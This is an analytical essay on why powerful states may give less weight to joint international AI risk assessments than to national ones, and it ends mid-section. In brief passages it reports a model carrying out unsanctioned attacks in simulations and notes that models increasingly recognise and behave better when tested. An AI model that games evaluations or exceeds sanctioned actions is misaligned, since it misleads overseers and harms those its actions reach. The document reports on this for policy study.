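# Why powerful states may discount jointly produced international AI risk assessments

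## Who assesses AI risk for governments, and what discounting means

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what an AI system can do, how it can fail or help someone cause harm, and how likely and how serious that harm is. Most assessments that governments now read concern general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, which can attempt a wide range of tasks. These assessments began to appear in large numbers after November 2023, when the British government brought together twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

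Officials can use two kinds of AI risk assessment. A national assessment is a finding by one state's own institute, regulator or security agency. A joint assessment is a finding by experts or officials acting under the authority of several states or an international body. The question is whether governments in the United States and China, where the most capable AI systems are built, give joint assessments less weight than their own, and if so why. Nobody has measured this directly for AI, so researchers mostly have to infer what officials believe from recorded votes, endorsements and decisions.

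### National assessors

The main civilian assessor in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. In 2026 the administration renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, using the president's preferred term for AI. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assess both American and "adversary" systems. They also have orders to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so the same office is responsible for both measurement and advocacy.

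An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's federal funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The story also described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, although in late November it issued draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how far AI helps a person carry out a task. The gap is in evaluations of named models, because those that NIST lists from 2026 all concern Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with American developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind,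 to test models before release, but the public sees little of the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their release and briefs the UK and allied governments on its findings. The British government funds AISI and pledged it an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI publishes many results, including some that are awkward for American companies. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

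China has no close equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris, began as a coalition of existing universities and institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than an agency with its own testing staff. Members run their own model tests, largely with state money, and the association represents them collectively abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though much of the assessment is about what content is permitted.

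Security agencies are the least visible national assessors of AI risk. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, and developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. In Britain, security and civilian bodies work together more closely. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes AISI as building on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

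### Joint assessors

The best-known joint assessment is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. The writers did no testing of their own. They describe the work in their disclaimer as a "synthesis of the existing research", so it is a synthesis report, an assessment that reviews published studies.

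The Safety Report is the leading joint assessment, but Britain's national assessor, AISI, supplies much of its staff. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five work for Bengio's institute in Montreal. The British state also owns the copyright. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK government had set the procedures for the first edition unilaterally and had given the chair full editorial control.

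The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and the UN secretariat supports their work. They too review existing research and do not test models. They first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and scheduled the launch of a preliminary report for 1 July.

The third joint body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), links government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Until late 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role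 as coordinator. The members provide their own staff. They have tried out some tests together, but they mainly produce agreement on method. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose, run and debug a test but explicitly excludes how to interpret the results. The guidance therefore doesn't tell governments how dangerous a particular model is, so it gives them no finding on that question to discount.

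### Why a review and a test are hard to compare

The Safety Report and CAISI's evaluations address different questions, so the fact that Washington uses CAISI's work and ignores the report does not show that it discounts joint assessments.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model's release. The first test used a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The second test used 41 real software flaws. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target computer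 runs, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

This is a model evaluation, a direct test of one system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An official can use it to decide whether to warn hospitals this month. The Safety Report covers subjects from cyberattacks to labour markets and human autonomy, and an official might use it to decide which of those deserves a budget. The report is also slower than an evaluation. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, so any figure on that subject in a yearly review is out of date before the next edition. The two also draw on different kinds of evidence. AISI and CAISI tested the American models in a form the public cannot use, with system-level safeguards switched off. The first version of the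 Safety Report, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out, had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data.

None of this makes the evaluation better than a review. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Someone who reads only one test result may never learn of this weakness, which a good review would cover.

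The Kimi K3 test also matters because two states produced it. An assessment can be national or joint, and either kind can review literature or test models. The Safety Report is a joint review. CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models are national tests, and the Kimi K3 study is a joint test, though only between close allies. ABC News mentions that the president has commissioned a report on AI risks from his own science advisers, which would be a national review. But the best-known joint assessments are reviews, while the best-known national ones are tests. An official who prefers a national assessment could therefore be choosing it because their own state produced it or because they wanted a test.

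### A test for discounting

Discounting a joint assessment here means giving a finding less weight because several states produced it, even though its content and quality are the same as those of a national one. Suppose CAISI tells an official in Washington that Kimi K3 reaches step 17 of 32. Now suppose the official had instead received the same result from the UN Panel, based on the same tests run equally well. If it would have changed the official's opinion less, the official would be discounting the joint assessment.

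Some arithmetic makes "moves less" exact. Say the official starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the model could break into a poorly defended company, which is odds of 1 to 4. The national version raises that to 60 per cent, odds of 3 to 2, so the odds have grown sixfold. The joint version raises it only to 33 per cent, odds of 1 to 2, and the odds have doubled. If B_N and B_J are the factors by which the national and the joint version multiply the odds, the size of the discount is

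d = 1 − log(B_J) / log(B_N)

which here comes to 1 − log 2 / log 6, or about 0.61. The official has thrown away some three-fifths of the evidence. A value of 0 means that the label makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the joint finding has no effect at all. The value can also be negative, when officials trust the joint version more than the national one.

"National" in this test means from the reader's own nation, so the test doesn't cover how an American official treats a finding from a Chinese institute. Discounting can be reasonable. Officials can rarely inspect the tests behind a number, so one who has learned that joint bodies tend to work with older data may use the label as a clue to quality. That official still counts as discounting in this test, because the quality was equal, but the habit may work well enough over many reports. Much of the disagreement between the competing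 views is about whether the habit is justified.

Nobody will observe the test in this pure form, because events happen only once. The closest alternative is an experiment in which researchers show officials identical findings under different labels.

### Believing, endorsing, citing and acting

The test is whether a government believes a finding. It can also do at least three other things with the finding: endorse it publicly, cite it in support of something, and act on it. Governments do some of these without the others more often than one might expect.

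In a hypothetical case, a joint panel reports that a freely downloadable AI model can break into the control systems of small water utilities. A large power's national security adviser believes the finding because a classified domestic test produced the same result a month earlier. Her government still refuses to endorse the report, because another chapter could support an international licensing scheme that the president dislikes. The trade minister thinks the danger is exaggerated but cites the finding in a speech because the model is foreign and he wants to ban it. The interior ministry then orders utilities to take the control systems offline because of the classified test, and would have done so without the panel's report.

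An outsider who sees the refusal, the speech and the order would misread all three. The refusal would look like evidence that the assessment was discounted, although the adviser believed all of it. The outsider would also mistake the speech for a sign of trust in the assessment and the order for a sign of its influence.

Endorsement is the easiest of the four to observe but among the weakest as evidence of belief. The American refusal to back the 2026 Safety Report, like the American vote at the UN over the Panel, may reflect what officials think of the science or what they think of the UN. Likewise, a small state can endorse a report that no one in its government has opened. Even nominating an expert commits a government to little, since Bengio and colleagues state that their text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

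### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

The usual starting point for explaining why a label would matter is research on environmental science. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) examines why some expert advice changes decisions while other, equally competent advice does not. It traces the difference to three judgements that users make. Credibility is whether users think the evidence and arguments are technically sound. Legitimacy is whether they think the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of people with other values and interests. Salience is whether they think the advice is relevant to a decision they face. The paper also finds that efforts to raise one of these often lower another.

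Pouget and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to accept an AI assessment if they help draft it, but that their involvement slows the drafting and can let political interests dilute the findings. Government involvement can therefore increase a report's legitimacy but reduce its credibility, and also its salience when the subject changes monthly. Secrecy creates a different problem. The NSA can draw on evidence that no public panel will see, which should make it more credible inside the government. But its director both shapes the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the credibility of the whole scheme because no one else can catch errors.

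Mitchell and colleagues (2006), in *Global Environmental Assessments*, added that credibility, legitimacy and salience are judgments audiences make about a report, and that different audiences judge the same report differently. This has already happened with the Safety Report. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for its first version recorded a dissent, calling the tone "excessively negative". In the forewords to the second edition, the British minister presents it as an essential tool for policymakers, while the Indian minister ties AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data, which are not the focus of a report on risks at the technical frontier. The Kimi K3 test would probably divide its readers more sharply. An official in London might find it sound, fair and useful, while one in Beijing could accept every number and still object that two rival governments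 had chosen the model, the tests and when to publish.

The discount is therefore unlikely to be the same for all governments and all joint bodies, and an explanation has to account for which governments discount which bodies. On one view, national assessments deserve more weight because a state's own assessors have better access to the models, work faster and answer to the people who must decide. On a second, the discount follows from conflicting interests, because a government expects slant (a systematic lean towards the conclusions that the producers prefer) in any assessment that its rivals helped to write. On a third, an outside assessment can carry more weight than a national one, because its authors are harder to suspect of saying what the government wants to hear.

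## The view that national assessments deserve more weight

The simplest argument for discounting joint assessments is that a leading AI state usually knows more about AI risk than an international panel does. Its officials can see unreleased models, question the people who tested them, and read intelligence that no panel receives. An official who gives a joint finding less weight for this reason is judging it by the quality of the evidence behind it.

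### Access to models, intelligence and staff

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do without its usual refusals. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA wants even broader access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the government's voluntary testing.

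A government can also question its own staff. An official who finds a CAISI result odd can ask the testers to run more attempts or explain what they left out. She has no authority to order such follow-up for the Safety Report, which contains no tests of its own to repeat.

Even Britain's access depends partly on Washington. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. One reason a senior US official gave was that "they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners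 received the models. Less than three weeks later, the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

No official in these reports questioned the quality of AISI's work, so the episode is evidence about access and shows little about whether officials believe such assessments. It supports the argument from access, since a UN panel could hardly expect better terms than a close ally. But it also weakens that argument as a criticism of joint bodies, because part of the American advantage came from the United States' decision to make everyone else wait.

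### How to weigh two estimates

Knowing more is a matter of degree, and statisticians have a standard rule for how much weight to give each of two estimates. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and the variance is the square of that. If the errors are independent and neither estimate leans in one direction, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

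w_J = (1 / s_J²) / (1 / s_J² + 1 / s_N²)

Here w_J is the weight on the joint estimate, and s_J and s_N are the standard errors of the joint and national estimates. The national estimate gets the rest of the weight.

Suppose an official wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use a new AI model to shut down a hospital network within a year. Her own institute puts the risk at 10 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A joint panel, pooling many studies, puts it at 40 per cent, with a standard error of 5. Weighting each estimate by its inverse variance (1/100 for the institute and 1/25 for the panel) gives the panel 80 per cent of the weight and produces a combined estimate of 34 per cent. On these numbers, she would be wrong to ignore the panel.

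Suppose she suspects the panel is slanted, perhaps because rival governments nominated some of its experts, but she doesn't know in which direction or by how much. She expresses this doubt as a standard deviation of 15 points. The variances add, so the panel's variance rises from 25 to 25 + 225 = 250. Its weight falls to about 29 per cent and the combined figure to about 19 per cent. Without any hostility to the panel, she has discounted its assessment by about 0.53 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1.

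Doubt of about 9 points over the panel's slant is enough to give the panel less weight than the institute, although the panel's standard error is half as large. Removing every other source of error would not restore the panel's weight, because the doubt about slant would still leave a variance of 225. The weight would rise only from 29 to 31 per cent.

The example simplifies a good deal. It assumes the panel is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it, whereas an official who expected it to exaggerate by 10 points should subtract those before weighting the estimates. It also assumes that she knows both standard errors, which in practice she would have to guess. The usual bell-shaped curve also fits small probabilities badly. With an estimate of 10 per cent and a standard error of 10 points, it puts about a sixth of the possibilities below zero, so a statistician would probably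 work with odds instead. Finally, few findings about AI are stated as a probability of harm. The Kimi K3 result shows how far the model got in one simulated network, and someone still has to judge what that means for hospitals.

Two sound estimates with standard errors of 10 and 5 should typically differ by about 11 points, but these differ by 30. The official therefore has good evidence that something is wrong with at least one of them, though she can't tell which from the gap alone. If she doubts only the panel's estimate, she is relying on something other than the numbers.

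### When a joint report repeats what a government knows

The formula also assumes that the two estimates rest on separate evidence. Suppose a model attempts 100 break-ins in the institute's tests and succeeds in 10. The institute publishes 60 of the attempts, including 9 of the successes. A joint panel reviews those 60 and reports a success rate of 15 per cent. An official who treated this as new evidence would add the two sets together, get 19 successes in 160 attempts, and raise her estimate to about 12 per cent. But she would be counting 60 attempts twice. Her estimate should stay at 10 per cent, because the panel saw only attempts that her institute had already counted.

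An official whose views don't change after reading such a report is not discounting it, since she would respond the same way to a second memo from her own institute about the same 60 attempts. This matters for interpreting the American record because the Safety Report is a synthesis of existing research. A government with a large technical staff may already hold much of what it contains, and a small state may hold almost none, so the two could react very differently while trusting the report equally. However, a government may hold a study without anyone there having read it alongside two hundred others, and even a well-informed official can learn from a synthesis that a result she relies on has failed elsewhere.

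### Delay and dilution

Joint assessments can also become less accurate before they are published. The best-known model for them is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Representatives of 195 governments must approve its summaries line by line, and Pouget and colleagues put the whole process at five to seven years. AI advances far too quickly for such a long process. If the length of task that a model can complete doubled every four months, a measurement only eight months old would show a quarter of the current figure.

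Approval also gives governments a chance to soften what they dislike. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. They think this danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, such as in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of the work on AI risk involves that kind of uncertainty. Broad membership can also make a report less substantial, because a panel that has to cover every member's concerns has less room for the dangers of the most advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend a separate yearly report on those systems, led by scientists with little input from governments.

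Delay and dilution are good reasons to take a joint reassurance less seriously, but they justify dismissing a joint warning only if the panel leans towards alarm, as Ireland's representative thought the first version of the Safety Report did. An old measurement of a rising capability is too low, and a compromise between worried and unworried governments probably understates the risk. A reader who thinks a panel's figure is too low for either reason should correct it upwards. If the official in the hospital example thought that compromise had taken 10 points off the panel's estimate, she should start from 50 per cent instead of 40, and her combined figure would rise from about 19 to about 21 per cent.

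The dilution argument also applies more to the IPCC than to today's AI panels. The Safety Report's chair had full editorial control over the first edition, and members of the UN Panel serve as individuals. Delay is the more serious problem for both, at least on questions where the answer changes within months. A year's delay matters much less on slower questions, such as how employers reorganise work around AI.

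### The disclosure dilemma

Joint bodies might produce better estimates if governments shared secret evidence with them. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, explains why governments often refuse. A state with private evidence that another state is breaking an international rule could put pressure on the violator by publishing it. But publication could also reveal how the state got the evidence, and the violator could then change its codes, move its equipment or arrest the informant. Carnegie and Carson call this harm an adaptation cost, and they call the choice between publishing and staying silent a disclosure dilemma. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept the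 information to themselves.

If a state publishes its conclusions without the sensitive details, outsiders cannot check them, and they know that the state has an interest in the outcome. Sharing the details with a few close allies helps little when the state needs to persuade many governments. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

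Carnegie and Carson's answer is an international body that receives the secret material, keeps it from other members, checks it with its own experts and publishes only the conclusions. The body needs good security and a reputation for impartiality. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the full set of nuclear proliferation cases and found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warn that states with secrets gain quiet influence over the body because they choose what to hand over. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, similarly considers such sharing risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but critical to verifying arms control agreements. The disputes over weapons inspections in Iraq more than a decade earlier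 are a well-known example of those risks.

Without a secure way to share secret evidence, governments withhold their best evidence from the joint panel, so it has less to work with and reaches less certain conclusions. Officials who have seen the secret evidence know what the panel missed and find its report easy to dismiss, which gives them even less reason to share next time.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information held by the British and American AI institutes by whether it is commercially sensitive or could help someone build more capable systems, and by whether a leak would endanger national security. She recommends that the institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident with the Network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share risk estimates, detailed test methods and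 the results of tests on released models. For now, they would withhold from the Network pre-release test results, access to unreleased models and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, though an institute might share some of these with one trusted ally. Thurnherr calls the scheme provisional, and her ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Under this scheme, the Network would receive methods for assessing danger but few test results, which would make joint assessment difficult.

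The dilemma may be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state that exposes a hidden reactor harms a rival, so it has something to gain from speaking. CAISI's most sensitive findings concern models from American companies, and sharing them would mostly expose the weaknesses of American products. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a state with little to gain stays silent. Their example of company secrets in a shipbuilding trade dispute is closer to AI. South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its firms' input costs, arguing that publication would help competitors, and outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation. If Washington refused to show its test results to an international panel, the panel would face the same uncertainty.

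### Slant and error in national assessments

The hospital example assumed that only the joint panel might be slanted, but CAISI's recent history makes that hard to defend. A Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), complained to the commerce secretary that the respected AI researcher Collin Burns had lasted only four days as CAISI's leader in April, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer. His replacement resigned after a few months, ABC News reported, and critics fear officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the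 new executive order. The pause was not complete, because the joint study of Kimi K3 appeared the following month. But a government that decides which results are published can give the public a slanted picture even if every test is sound.

Companies are another source of pressure. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department has made it the industry's main contact in the government. Thurnherr warns that developers who lose trust in an institute may withhold information that the law doesn't force them to provide, which gives the institute a reason to be careful about what it says. Nobody has shown that CAISI softened a finding to keep developers' trust, but an official who adds 15 points of doubt for a panel's possible politics could reasonably add the same for CAISI. If she does, the national variance becomes 325 while the panel's stays at 250. The panel's weight goes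 back up to about 57 per cent, and the combined figure to about 27 per cent.

Privileged access also belongs to a few officials rather than the whole state. In a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. Budd pointed out that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The White House also finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and later declined to hand over key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The argument from access is strong for an official who can read the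 classified results, but a senator or a hospital regulator may have nothing better than the Safety Report.

Joint panels have one statistical advantage of their own, which is that the mistakes of many authors can cancel out. Suppose 16 research teams each estimate a risk with a standard error of 20 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of only 5, as in the hospital example. If the errors are partly shared, the formula is

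s_avg = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where s is each team's standard error, n is the number of teams and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of just 0.25 the standard error of the average is about 11 points, slightly worse than the single institute's 10, and even a thousand teams would only bring it down to 10. Some shared errors are likely in AI. If models behave better when they recognise a test, for example, every team that relies on tests will underestimate the danger together.

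A panel therefore gains most from authors who have worked separately and with different methods. Thurnherr similarly warns of a "monoculture" in research and argues that several institutes should scrutinise some results, even if this duplicates work. On her own list of what is safe to share, standards and testing software carry the least risk if they leak, but institutes that all adopt the same ones will tend to make the same mistakes.

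## The view that the discount follows from conflicting interests

On this view, the science is good enough, and states discount joint assessments because of conflicting interests. Better evidence should reassure an official who doubts the quality of an assessment, but it does much less for one who doubts the motives behind it. The people who produce an assessment may want to push the reader towards a particular response. The reader may also want to avoid the conclusion, because accepting it would support limits on her own country's industry or give an international body a say over it. Politicians often express both suspicion of the producers and reluctance to accept the conclusion in one speech, but only the suspicion necessarily makes them believe the assessment less.

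### How a small conflict of interest makes advice vague

The standard economic model of suspect advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender faces no penalty for lying and the receiver can't check the message, so economists call it cheap talk. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected an error in one proof, and the result still holds.

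Suppose the sender is an international panel and the receiver is an official in Washington. The panel knows how serious a risk is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the official knows only that every value is equally likely. She chooses a response on the same scale, from doing nothing to the strictest controls, and wants it to match the risk. The panel wants the response to exceed the risk by a fixed amount b, called the bias. If the risk is m and the response is y, the official's loss is (y − m)² and the panel's is (y − m − b)². *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of teaching slides from Duke University, works through this version.

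Suppose the bias is 0.05, meaning the panel wants the official to respond as if the risk were 0.05 higher than it is. If she believed every number, a panel that saw a risk of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the response it wanted. But she would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the panel would report 0.50 instead, she would subtract 0.10, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't tell her what the panel saw. Rough categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can still inform her, because claiming the next category up would often produce a stronger response than the panel wants.

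One condition fixes where the categories begin and end. When the risk lies exactly on a boundary, the panel must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. The official answers each message with the midpoint of its category, so the panel's preferred response at the boundary has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. For boundaries a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, that gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

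Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.2. Three categories fit on the scale, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The official's three possible responses are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. At a bias of 0.25, a second category would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so only one category remains, and the official chooses 0.50 whatever the panel reports.

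The categories get broader at higher levels of risk. If the true risk is 0.90, an institute that shared the official's aims could raise her estimate from 0.50 to 0.90. The panel, with the same knowledge, could raise it only to 0.73. She is right to discount the joint finding. An official who knows that a panel habitually overstates risks by 10 points can subtract them, but this fails when the panel expects the subtraction and adjusts for it.

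Her typical error, about 0.13, is also far larger than the bias itself, though smaller than the 0.29 she would have without advice. If she had promised in advance to adopt whatever response the panel wanted, her error would have been only 0.05. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that a receiver in a cheap-talk model cannot make such a promise. Governments rarely make one to an international body either, so they keep their independence but lose some of the information the body could have given them.

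Distrust can also sustain itself. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk model has an outcome in which the messages carry no information. If the official ignores the panel, its members gain nothing by choosing their words carefully, and if they don't, she is right to ignore them. Economists usually assume that the two sides will reach the most informative outcome, since both prefer it in this version of the model, but that assumption is optimistic for Washington and a UN panel.

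### A panel that includes a rival's nominees

In this model, an expert is biased if he would still want stricter rules than the official after the two had agreed on the risk. An expert who wants stricter rules only because he thinks the risk is greater has a different estimate, not a bias. Outsiders can seldom tell which is the case. In September 2025, Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the findings of the Safety Report and, in the same speech, backed international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Depending on how much they trusted him, readers would see either an advocate using the report or a scientist alarmed by the evidence.

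Bengio now also co-chairs the UN Panel. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that he and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the Panel's first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out reduces the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because anyone who wants a particular policy can still choose which dangers to stress.

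Newsday names two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, and two Americans among the Panel's 40 members. Nobody has shown that either Chinese member tries to slant the text. Suppose that both wanted a response 0.4 higher than an American official does, while the other 38 members shared her aims. If the final text reflected a simple average of the members' wishes, its bias would be 0.02, and the text could still convey five categories. If the same two members could hold out until they got the wording they wanted, the bias would be close to 0.4 and she would learn nothing from the text.

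The Panel's working rules therefore matter more than the number of rival nominees. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the Panel to write its own. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain's representative urged them to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

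A rival's nominee could lean either way. A Chinese expert with national interests in mind might exaggerate the dangers of the most advanced American models in one chapter and play down those of freely downloadable Chinese models in another. Other members may have commercial reasons to prefer a weak response. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

Ukraine gave an unusually clear example of a state objecting to who produces an assessment. It supported the creation of the Panel but abstained on the appointments because of the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), records that Ukraine's representative cited a potential conflict of interest arising from his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

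### Where the model fits badly

The panel in the model cannot prove any of its claims, but much of a real assessment can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Withholding tends to fail in those models because if a panel known to favour strict controls shows no proof of serious danger, a sceptical official concludes that it has none. The panel therefore has a strong reason to show whatever proof it has.

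The Kimi K3 result belongs in this second family, since another team with the model and the simulated network could repeat the test. A judgement about how likely people are to lose control of AI within ten years is much closer to cheap talk. The choice of which studies to include falls in between, because an official can check each study cited but seldom knows what the panel left out.

Officials can also consult several advisers. In one result that Wolitzky presents, two biased advisers who know the same facts both tell the truth, because the official would respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts them both. Such a threat is often unrealistic. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for outcomes that hold up when advisers might observe the facts with some error, and found that the advisers again reveal only part of what they know. Lu also found that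 it helps to consult advisers whose biases are small and opposite. An American and a Chinese expert might therefore tell an official more than either could alone, provided she hears from them separately instead of getting a single agreed text from a panel.

An official may believe a biased panel's ranking of risks even when he doesn't believe its estimates of their size. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. He gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer believes him, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a panel that wanted as much regulation as possible, of any kind, could credibly rank cyberattacks above job losses. The official might then move money from job losses to cyberattacks while ignoring the panel's view of how much to spend in total.

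Finally, the model covers a single decision, but the Safety Report comes out every year, and its writers would damage their reputations if they were caught exaggerating. This risk probably restrains them less than it restrains weather forecasters, because a warning about a rare catastrophe can go untested for decades.

### A reader who does not want the conclusion

Now suppose the official trusts the panel completely. She believes there is a 40 per cent chance that a new kind of model will cause a disastrous cyberattack unless the government restricts its release. The attack would do damage worth 100 and the restriction would cost American developers 30, so the restriction is worth imposing whenever the chance of an attack is above 30 per cent. If the finding came from CAISI, she would accept it and restrict the release.

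If the finding came from the UN Panel, accepting it would also strengthen the case for international rules that she opposes. She counts that as a further loss of 30, which raises her threshold to 60 per cent, so she rejects the finding. Her belief is the same in both cases, so the discount in her belief is zero.

The official reacts to joint production itself because accepting a joint report has an extra disadvantage for her. If she merely disliked the conclusion, she would resist it from any source, including her own institute. Over time, her reluctance may also affect what she believes, since someone who gains from doubting a report has a reason to search hard for its flaws.

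An official may object to a body's authority or to its findings. If she rejects its authority, she denies that it should make or guide decisions, though she may think everything in its report is true. If she rejects a finding, she thinks it is wrong or exaggerated, whoever produced it. One way to tell the two objections apart is to imagine that CAISI had published the same text, in which case only the objection to the finding would remain.

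### What American officials have objected to

The Trump administration set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), under a heading about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It complained that too many efforts by the UN, the G7 and several other bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance.

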